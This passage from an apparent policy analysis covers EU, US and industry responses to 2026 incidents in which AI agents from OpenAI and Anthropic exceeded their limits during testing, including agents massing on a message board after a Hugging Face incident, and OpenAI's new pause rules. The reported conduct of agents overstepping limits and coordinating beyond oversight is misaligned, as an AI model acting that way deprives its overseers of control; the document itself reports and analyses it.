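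On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or slip to January. Two days later *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted a spokesperson as saying the Commission had so far sent only requests for information and was assessing the replies.

The AI Act is hard to apply to these incidents because it exempts research, and both companies' agents were taking tests. The Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research, but lawyers dispute whether the Act reaches that far, as Constantin (2026) also notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. If it does not, Europe's strongest powers would begin only after the stage at which these incidents happened. The incidents also happened before 2 August, when the Commission's enforcement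 powers took effect.

### Washington's task force

President Trump announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, according to the Washington Examiner. The agents that exceeded their limits that summer came from American companies, while an intelligence chief is a plausible choice to watch for threats from abroad. The task force also does not by itself create any duties for those companies.

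In November Bloomberg reported that Trump had told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". This is a serious obstacle to Burnham's compact, because the G20 works by consensus and most of the leading developers are American. Shared testing standards might survive the objection, since countries could adopt them voluntarily, but a binding duty to report incidents probably would not.

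### What the companies are preparing for

Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies have been planning for the aftermath of a catastrophe. The executives expect a large event, most likely a cyber attack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Curi they expected a major event within six to twelve months. OpenAI said it rehearses a range of scenarios and does not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

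Much of this planning is political. The companies fear that the public and Congress will turn on them, and they are mainly educating members of Congress so that the industry can shape whatever laws follow. One bipartisan proposal would require an off switch for advanced AI, though experts doubt that anyone could turn off every system. Curi's account contains little about how companies would help a hospital or water supplier recover.

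OpenAI responded more practically to the Hugging Face incident. It paused part of the training of its latest models, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold in late August. It is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rightly requires them to justify continuing. Half an hour is also fairly quick compared with the pace of events in July, when more than 50 agents joined the message board within a few hours of its first message.

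The rule applies only at OpenAI, which expects other developers' models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. Anyone will be able to run the open-source models, even without a security team to alert.
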